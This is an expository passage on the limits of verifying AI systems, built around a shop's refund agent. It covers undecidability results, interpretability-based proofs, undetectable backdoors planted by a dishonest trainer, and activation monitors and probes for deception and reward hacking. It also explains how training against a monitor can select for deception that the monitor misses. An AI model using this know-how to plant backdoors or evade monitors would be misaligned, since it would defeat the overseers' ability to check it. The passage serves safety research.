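Ordinary training reaches about 95 percent accuracy on unaltered photos from this set. Protection against changes of 2 levels therefore lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and protection against changes of 8 levels lowers it by almost 40. If the shop's classifier had similar results, the shop would get a proof about manipulated photos but would have to accept many more wrong decisions about honest customers' photos. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong label only sends the claim to a member of staff.

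The timeouts make it hard to compare the two networks trained for changes of 2 levels. The standard network is robust on between 66.0 and 72.6 percent of the photos, and the wide one on between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, depending on how many of the photos that timed out are counted as robust. The wide network might be more robust, but 1,000 seconds per photo is not enough for the verifier to prove it. Training for larger changes nearly eliminates the timeouts but lowers accuracy much more.

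In theory, the loss of accuracy is avoidable. Neural networks are well known to be able to approximate any continuous function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes an extension of this result, which shows that every such function can be approximated by a network that simple ranges can verify. However, the known construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain, so it does not give developers a practical way to build such a network.

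### How far this is from language models

VGG-16 was the largest network in both competitions. The companies with the strongest language models generally do not publish the models' sizes, but Qwen3-235B, the open model that gave 80 different replies about Feynman, has about 235 billion weights, roughly 1,700 times as many as VGG-16.

The comparison is even less favourable for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 weights, about one three-millionth as many as Qwen3-235B. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Each of the 200 questions about them allowed pixel values to change by only one brightness level, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 unanswered.

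Transformers are harder to bound because they multiply varying quantities by each other. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest upper bound made of straight lines allows their product to be 1 when both are zero. Multiplication also has no on or off state to split on. Tools can divide the ranges of p and q into smaller pieces, but each split reduces the error without removing it.

One way round this is to verify a small network attached to a language model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two such classifiers, each with about 4,000 weights. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each test sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around these points. The property to verify is that the classifier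 gives every point in the box the right label.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These results do not translate directly into statements about language. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only rewordings that fall inside the box, and it does not check the language model's conversion of text into numbers.

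Other researchers have worked on the language model itself. The prompt-by-prompt checks by Gross and colleagues avoid bounding the network's internal values. In September 2026, members of the NeuralSAT team posted *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a way to represent sets of values, as the ranges and lines above do, so this work tries to extend bound propagation to language models.

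For the refund agent, the property would have to hold for every message a customer could write, and these messages do not lie in a small region around one example. A box containing the numerical form of every possible word at every position would probably give bounds too loose to be useful. A payment call of 20 tokens also takes 20 successive runs of the network, each depending on the tokens chosen before it, so a proof would have to track the uncertainty through all of them.

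## What no verifier can decide

The photo classifier has finitely many neurons, so in exact arithmetic its verifier would always reach an answer given enough time. This is not true of programs in general. Suppose the refund agent can also write small programs, for instance to process a day's claims together, and the shop wants to decide from each program's code whether to let it run. No verifier, however much computing power it has, can correctly decide for every such program whether the program obeys the $100 rule.

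### Solve a puzzle, then pay

The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G runs for ever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs for ever". When G receives its own text, D's answer about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

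Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w, without contacting the payment service.
2. If M stops, pay out $140 without approval.

This program breaks the $100 rule exactly when M stops on w. A verifier that could decide whether any given program breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem. If M searches for a solution to a puzzle, this program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

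*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which M goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still open. A proof of it would prove this program safe. The theorem allows such proofs for single programs and rules out only a method that works for all of them.

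### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the same construction. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and some program q has it. Then the program "run M on w, then do what q does" has the property exactly when M stops on w. If the silent program has the property instead, the proof uses a q that lacks it.

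The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The shop can easily check whether a program contains a call to the payment service and reject any that does. If payments require such a call, every program that passes obeys the $100 rule. The check is sound, but it also rejects every program that pays legitimate refunds.

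### What evidence can confirm

A verifier that sometimes runs forever could still be useful if it eventually confirmed every program that has the required property. Pérez-Acle worked out when such a verifier can exist.

| Requirement | Can every violation be confirmed? | Can all compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $100 without approval | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever a secret value is | No | No |
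| Give every customer an answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

Running an unsafe program for long enough confirms the violation, but no method can confirm that a program is safe for every safe program. If one could, engineers could apply it to the puzzle program while also running M on w. Either M would stop or the method would confirm that the puzzle program is safe, which would solve the halting problem.

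A verifier can test whether the program leaks its secret by running it once with each of two secret values and comparing everything it publishes, ignoring the timing. If the two reports differ in the first word, the leak is confirmed. If one report is only a line longer, the leak is not confirmed, because the other run may have finished or may just be slow. Two reports that match so far may also differ later. The promise that every customer will get an answer is a liveness property, so no log can show a violation, since the answer could still come after the log ends. Logs can't prove that the promise holds either, because the next customer may not get an answer even if a million others did.

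By the same reasoning, a verifier can confirm every case of compliance with a requirement about visible behaviour only if, in each case, a finite record of the program's actions establishes compliance, whatever the program does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. This makes the rule easier to check but can weaken it, because a program that asks for approval before its first payment may not ask before its second.

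A sound verifier will always fail to certify some safe programs, however many rules are added to it. For any such verifier, one can write a program that searches for the verifier's certificate that the program is safe, and makes an unsafe payment of $140 if it finds one. A sound verifier can never issue that certificate, so the program never pays and is safe, but the verifier cannot certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its verifier.

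### The price of a time limit

If the shop stops every program after T steps, a verifier can check the $100 rule by running the program for T steps in isolation. A verifier that is right about every program must take at least a constant fraction of T steps on some of them. Otherwise, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text and then, before the time limit, does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can be much faster.

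Real computers have finite memory, which also makes every question decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must repeat a state and loop. For 100 bits, going through all the states at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. By the same argument as before, any verifier that is always right must take time that grows in this way.

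### Tests on random programs

The programs in these proofs are built to defeat a verifier. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to verify, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones with 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action at some point. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, tests of 8, 16 and 32 steps missed 30.2, 2.9 and 0.2 percent respectively. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

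For the rule about secrets, up to 0.37 percent of compliant programs failed the test however long it ran. All of these failing programs examined in the longest tests published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so each program's two reports differed in length no matter when the test stopped.

These results suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. However, the error counts leave out programs whose true status could not be determined, which probably include hard cases. Random instructions are also a poor model of what an AI agent would write, especially one that had learned which programs get past the shop's checks.

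### Where randomness adds difficulty

Running an ordinary program until it stops proves that it stops on that input. If the program tosses coins, a run that stops proves only that stopping is possible. The usual requirement for such programs is almost-sure termination, meaning that the program stops with probability 1.

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) proves that deciding whether a random program stops with probability 1 on a single input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program stops on every input. The proof turns an ordinary program Q into a random one that tosses a coin until it gets heads, counts the tails, and runs Q on the input with that number. Every input has a positive chance of being chosen. If Q runs forever on even one of them, the probability of stopping is below 1, so the random program stops with probability 1 exactly when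 Q stops on every input. In general, no finite amount of running can confirm or refute that a random program stops with probability 1.

For the refund agent, this affects the promise that a customer gets a decision with probability 1 more than it affects the limit on overpayments. To confirm that the probability of an overpayment is greater than 0.002, a program can follow all possible coin tosses for more and more steps and add up the probabilities of the runs that overpay. If the true probability is above 0.002, the sum eventually passes that value. The program can therefore refute "at most 0.002" whenever it is false, but no program can always confirm it when it is true, as with "never". For a finite Markov chain, value iteration can also approach the probability from above, but Kaminski and Katoen show that no algorithm does this for every random program. A supermartingale certificate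 can still prove an upper bound for a particular program.

Questions about a system with only a few states can be undecidable if someone has to act without seeing its state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Suppose a fraudster chooses a sequence of messages without seeing the agent's state, and the shop wants to know whether any sequence leads to an overpayment with probability above 1 percent. The fraudster can only work with the probability of each state, and even with four states there can be infinitely many combinations of these probabilities.

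The shop can avoid this by assuming that the fraudster sees everything. The problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which value iteration can handle. Since extra information can't make the best attack worse, the result is a valid upper bound on how well the real fraudster can do, though it may be much too high. Limiting the number of messages also makes the question decidable.

### Transformers that read texts of any length

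Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer accepts at least one input. They studied encoders, which read a whole text and then accept or reject it, as a shop's filter for customer messages might. To prove that the filter never accepts a certain kind of message, the shop has to answer a question of this type.

Whether an idealised transformer encoder accepts any text at all is undecidable. The proof uses a puzzle in which coloured tiles must fill a triangle so that neighbouring tiles match. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder looks up each tile's neighbours using attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. The encoder accepts exactly the correct tilings, so deciding whether it accepts any text would also decide whether a correct tiling of some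 size exists, which no algorithm can do for every set of tiles.

This encoder differs from real ones in two ways. It needs numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer, and each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas most transformers spread their attention using softmax. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for softmax attention.

With a fixed number of bits per value, it becomes decidable whether an encoder accepts any text. The encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts any text, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. But searching all those texts is impractical, and for encoders with arbitrary position codes the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The NP-complete problems of ordinary ReLU networks are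 widely believed, but not proven, to have no such algorithm either.

A maximum text length also makes the problem decidable. Deployed language models have such a limit, so undecidability does not prevent their verification. But with 32,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, the number of possible inputs has about 4.5 million digits.

### Stronger claims about AI

Some researchers conclude from results like these that advanced AI can never be verified. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) relies mainly on an infinite regress, in which every proof needs a verifier, which needs its own verifier, and so on. It argues that "a 100% accurate verification is not possible, even in theory", and calls AI unverifiable for that reason.

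The regress is a good reason to distrust complicated verifiers, such as the competition tools that gave wrong answers. But it applies equally to a pocket calculator, so it doesn't show that AI is especially hard to verify. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can make errors steadily less likely, which is all that engineers normally expect from it. The paper also proposes, without proof, that more capable systems are harder to control.

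*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a theorem about records that each contain an input, the system's output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound proof system cannot prove, for any specific record, that it both complies with the policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one for such a record, then print that record, whose complexity would therefore be no higher than n.

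The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's main conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. Certifying compliance doesn't require proving anything about complexity. A record that contains a million random letters followed by a payment of $90 is very complex, but a verifier only has to read the amount to prove that the payment was at most $100. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to every output. If the conclusion were true, this would not help with the records that a fixed verifier can't certify, because the attached proofs would also have to be valid in some fixed system.

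Gumbau Mezquita defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. The central theorem is that if a fixed procedure for self-modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every starting system whether the next modification preserves that system's safety status. As stated, the theorem covers only properties that a program with no output lacks. This excludes prohibitions such as the $100 rule, which a program with no output satisfies, but a similar proof works for them.

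The paper also claims that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This is wrong, because a question that no general method can answer may still have a provable answer in particular cases. If an agent learns about new products every day but never changes the code that controls payments, engineers could prove that it will always obey the $100 rule. The theorem also does not apply to a system that installs a new version only with a valid proof that the version is safe, because such a system never replaces a safe version with an unsafe one.

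The argument that every limited verifier can be fooled has a similar gap, because "limited" here means that the verifier looks only at a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs. Testing is limited in this way, but a proof can use the program's code. The proof about the network with two neurons covered infinitely many inputs by splitting them into two cases.

In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single, fixed finite system can be checked, but replies that no algorithm can decide every safety question about all possible finite configurations. This is true, though a developer needs answers only about the system being built. Some proofs even cover a system at every size, such as Lamport's proof about a buffer with room for b messages.

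In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. To count as an AGI, it must have some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

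In the simplest version, a program queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. If the answer is yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system never answers yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who assume the system is safe can prove that the program stops, but the system can't give that answer without making it false.

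The proof is valid, but under its definition, failing one contrived problem disqualifies a system from being AGI, even if it outperforms people at everything else. A person would face the same difficulty if asked the same question about a program that depends on their answer. "Safe" here also refers to true statements, not harmless actions, so the theorem has no bearing on whether the refund agent can be kept from overpaying. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case and that looser definitions may be enough in practice.

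### Refusing what cannot be proved

All these theorems concern a verifier that must handle every program. Engineers can write programs they can prove correct, and a gatekeeper can refuse the rest. For this to work, according to Pérez-Acle, the gatekeeper needs a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. The set may leave out other safe programs.

Gatekeepers of this kind are already in use. The Linux kernel accepts extensions in a format called eBPF only if its verifier can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the author of a program does the difficult work of finding a proof and supplies it with the program, so the recipient only has to check it. A program without a proof does not run.

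The drawback is that the gatekeeper turns away some safe programs, and how many depends on the rule and the method. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them as never performing the forbidden action. For the rule about secrets, they certified only 42.6 percent of the programs whose status was known. Cruder methods reject a larger share of safe systems as the systems grow. In another test, a gatekeeper that admitted only systems with no forbidden action anywhere in their description accepted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states, but 47.3 percent of those with five.

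A programmer can often rewrite a rejected program so that it is easy to verify. In the puzzle program, the programmer only needs to send the payment through a guard that checks for approval. The program then obeys the $100 rule whether or not the puzzle has a solution, so the proof doesn't require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

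## Whether understanding a model's internals helps

A gatekeeper can prove that an AI-written program sends every payment through a guard, even if no one knows why the AI wrote it that way. α,β-CROWN's proofs also didn't require knowing what any neuron responds to. A model's opacity is therefore a separate difficulty from its size, and it doesn't rule out proof.

Not understanding a model's internals makes verification harder in two ways. A short proof has to exploit some regularity in the network, and engineers usually find that regularity only by working out how the network does its job. Some requirements also refer to what happens inside the model, and nobody can write these precisely without knowing what to refer to.

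### Requirements about the inside of a model

The $100 rule mentions payments and approvals, which both appear in the shop's records. Suppose the shop also requires that the agent never intend to deceive a customer. The agent breaks this rule only if it has the right information and says something else to mislead the customer. A false statement alone doesn't break the rule, because the agent may have misread the order. To express this rule as Φ, someone has to specify which of the model's activations represent its information about the order and which represent its aim.

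Engineers could pick a pattern of activations that usually appears when the model writes something false, and prove that the pattern never occurs. The proof could be correct and still useless, because the model might deceive people while showing a different pattern.

The shop can instead require something about visible behaviour, for example that every delivery date the agent gives matches the database. This is much easier to check, but an agent can still mislead customers while giving correct dates.

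### Shorter proofs of accuracy

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this understanding shortens proofs about a model's performance. (Jason Gross is not the Gross who built Markov chains from language models.) They trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

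All the models learned much the same method. The attention a number gets increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and the model then copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. Each one calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 models. The last column shows how many numbers a proof must still take from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them.

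| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about this type of transformer. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the simplified versions keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other number from the input, as in 12, 40, 12, 25 or 7, 40, 7, 25. If the model answers 40 for all of these, it also answers 40 for the original. If it fails on one, the proof counts the original as an error even though the model may get it right. This strategy cuts the proof's computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the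 bound by less than five points.

The last two rows differ because of a small piece of understanding. Suppose a score is f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y is 0 or 10, and z is −1 or 1. The lowest possible score is −1. Minimizing each part separately gives −10 for f and −1 for g, so the bound is −11. Someone who knows that g depends mostly on y can take g's average over z, which is y, subtract it from g and add it to f. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is exact. Gross and colleagues knew where to do this because they had found which parts of the model barely vary.

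Even the second strategy proves only that the error rate is at most 4.7 percent, although the true rate is about 0.08 percent. An auditor who ran one of these models on 10,000 random inputs and saw eight errors would get an upper bound of about 0.14 percent, though only with 95 percent confidence. The advantage of the proofs is that the computation they need grows slowly as the input gets longer. Adding a fifth number to the input multiplies the computation needed to try every input by about 80, but multiplies the computation needed for the second strategy by only about 1.6.

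### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a network always leaves something out, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained part could have. Suppose a score contains 10,000 unexplained terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, their sum is usually between −2 and 2. But without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum of −100.

This happened even in a model with one layer. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and one pattern in that product is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless. They could avoid this only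 by multiplying the matrices out, which is the work they were trying to save.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, of a kind people can understand, why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough to produce compact proofs for large models. Their models also lacked the layers of neurons that ordinary transformers have between attention steps. They learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

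The method has had more influence as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that turns any proposed account of how a network works into a guaranteed bound. A better account gives a tighter bound or a proof that takes less computation. In the max-finding models, strategies that kept only the main attention pattern tended to give tighter bounds when that pattern described the model more faithfully, even when the proofs were equally long. This test is useful in interpretability research because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong.

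### Estimates where a proof costs too much

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work on compact proofs, wants to drop the worst-case assumption. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, with explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language. A heuristic explanation may treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 10,000 leftover terms, it would estimate the typical size of the sum as about 1, though such an estimate can be too high or too low.

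The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a model's internals could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

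The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produces all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Testing can't establish independence at that level, which is also Butler and Finelli's objection to voting software. The center proposes deducing independence from the model's structure instead, which requires an explanation that includes any common cause.

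Its researchers call an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a program has about a million possible inputs, and a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate with no further information about the program would be 0.0001, because it counts 1 for each tested input and keeps the prediction of 0 for the rest. Sampling would mislead anyone testing a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, so there is a reason to avoid its assumption even though the mechanistic estimate looks perverse here.

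According to the center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation of about its own size or less that makes mechanistic estimates at least as good as sampling. With as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimate should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The averaging is there because an explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer to one question. In a stronger version, finding the explanation takes about as much computing time as training the network did.

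The principle covers only matching sampling, but the Alignment Research Center expects much better results for networks with a lot of structure. For example, a program might read 100 bits and output 1 on 49 percent of inputs instead of the expected 50 percent. Noticing the difference takes about 10,000 random runs. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, running the program once for each of their 1,024 combinations gives the exact answer.

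People don't need to understand such an explanation. It can be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it. If this works, a model could be analysed even if people couldn't understand it. That would contradict the view Muehlhauser summarised in 2013, that further checks depend on people being able to inspect a system's workings.

The results so far concern much simpler networks. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team turned to plain layered networks with random weights after Wu and Hilton's experiments with rare outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) showed, in theory and in experiments, that a mechanistic method is more efficient than sampling for wide networks of this kind.

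The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and variances, one layer at a time, without running the network. For instance, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU is about 0.4, and the method uses this figure to calculate the next layer's statistics.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the first step in a proof by induction and says trained networks will probably be much harder. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the result doesn't show whether anyone can find and use the structure that training creates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, says the team has no exact definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't yet fully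 understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, says he thinks an explanation very likely exists, but that finding explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the models. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

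Even an accurate estimate that a failure has probability 10⁻¹⁸ would not be a sound upper bound on that probability, which level 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verification scale requires. It could still be the best evidence available about failures too rare to appear in any test.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Suppose the shop pays a dishonest contractor to train its photo classifier. The contractor could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer. With the key, the contractor can flip the label of any photo by altering the photo very slightly, then sell this service to people who want refunds.

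Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspection can't always reveal a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier. Their two main results assume that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as experts believe.

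One result applies to every classifier. An inspector who can only run the original and altered versions, however many times, will not find an input on which they differ. The result doesn't apply to an inspector who can read the weights, so looking inside may help.

The other proof covers inspectors who have everything, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals those numbers, because the tampered numbers look random. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open which other popular training methods allow such a backdoor, so there is no such proof for large language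 models.

These results limit verifiers as well as human inspectors. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored classifier as robust. If it is also efficient, it must refuse to certify almost every honest classifier from the same training method, since otherwise one could use its verdicts to tell the two kinds apart. The argument doesn't apply to certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a program can check quickly. A backdoored network would fail that check, at least for input changes within the proved limit. The theorem also doesn't cover slow verifiers, but they may never finish.

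The shop has several ways to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor ran the training correctly, but this requires much more computation from the contractor and doesn't work if the shop also relies on the contractor to design the training. It can train the classifier a little further, but the paper shows that one type of backdoor survives this. It can also use randomized smoothing, which means classifying many noisy copies of each photo and using the most common answer. This works if the shop knows how large the alterations can be, but a contractor who knows how much noise the shop will add can plan for larger alterations.

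Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished model would be hopeless, so the Alignment Research Center plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. Watching would not be enough for the backdoors that depend only on tampered random numbers, because every step after the numbers are chosen is carried out correctly. The observer would also have to control the random numbers.

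### Turning activations into text

Companies that need to check their models today have mostly stopped waiting for complete explanations of how they work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim was to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact, which has proved difficult. Since 2025 it has shifted towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

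This is partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent misbehaviour, including the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, has also made it more urgent to find out why a model acted as it did.

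The most promising tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

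In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". A text description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written about one. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using.

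The tool has also helped researchers find faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

However, the descriptions can be false. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims are more reliable if they recur at several neighbouring points in the text. The reconstructions also capture only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, so a description could miss something in the rest that matters for safety.

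### What a monitor's alert is worth

Anthropic bases monitors for its deployed models on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Other monitors use probes, small classifiers that detect a particular signal in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating on tasks, and that probes detect it while the model works. Christiano's claim that nobody can tell from a model's activations that something has gone wrong is therefore too strong, at least for kinds of failure that researchers have already studied.

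A probe or a description of a model's internals provides evidence with an error rate. Suppose the refund agent tries to deceive a customer in one conversation out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are correct. About one in 100,000 of the conversations it doesn't flag is deceptive. The monitor is valuable because it makes undetected deception ten times rarer, but it doesn't prove whether any particular conversation is deceptive.

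A certificate covers every case in the model, and a simple program can check it. A description of activations is much harder to check because the program that writes it is itself a large neural network. That network also samples its words at random, so the same activations can produce two different descriptions.

The error rate is also hard to measure because, unlike payments, a model's beliefs aren't recorded in a log that an auditor could compare with the alerts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only indirectly whether their tool can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. The tool reported the suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is some evidence that the tool works, but it doesn't show how many cases it misses.

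Testers can plant deceptive behaviour in a model and count how often the monitor finds it. If the monitor finds all 100 independent cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 3 percent for that kind of deception. This bound may not hold for deception that nobody planted, or for a new version of the model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

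How developers use the monitor can also change its error rate. If they train against it until the alerts stop, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or its activations may have changed so that the monitor no longer recognises deception. Developers can't tell which happened from the alerts alone. They can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for checking, but if they keep choosing model versions that pass this check, they gradually select for versions whose deception it misses.

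## Whether less brittle systems are safer

Suppose the shop's engineers retrain the refund agent until it asks for approval of a $140 refund whether the customer writes "$140" or "one hundred and forty dollars". The agent now copes with far more rewordings, interruptions and odd requests, so it is less brittle and probably safer for most customers. But it could still pay $140 without approval if a fraudster finds one of the few wordings that still fail. The agent may also give the same wrong answer every time, or skilfully pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

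### The average and the worst case

If there are 10,000 equally common ways to word a certain complaint, and the retraining cuts the number that cause an overpayment from 100 to one, the failure probability for honest customers falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A fraudster who knows the remaining wording still gets overpaid every time, so the worst case is as bad as before.

The retraining does make a failing wording harder to find. A fraudster who tries the wordings in random order needs about 100 attempts on average before the retraining and about 5,000 after. This helps only until someone publishes a failing wording.

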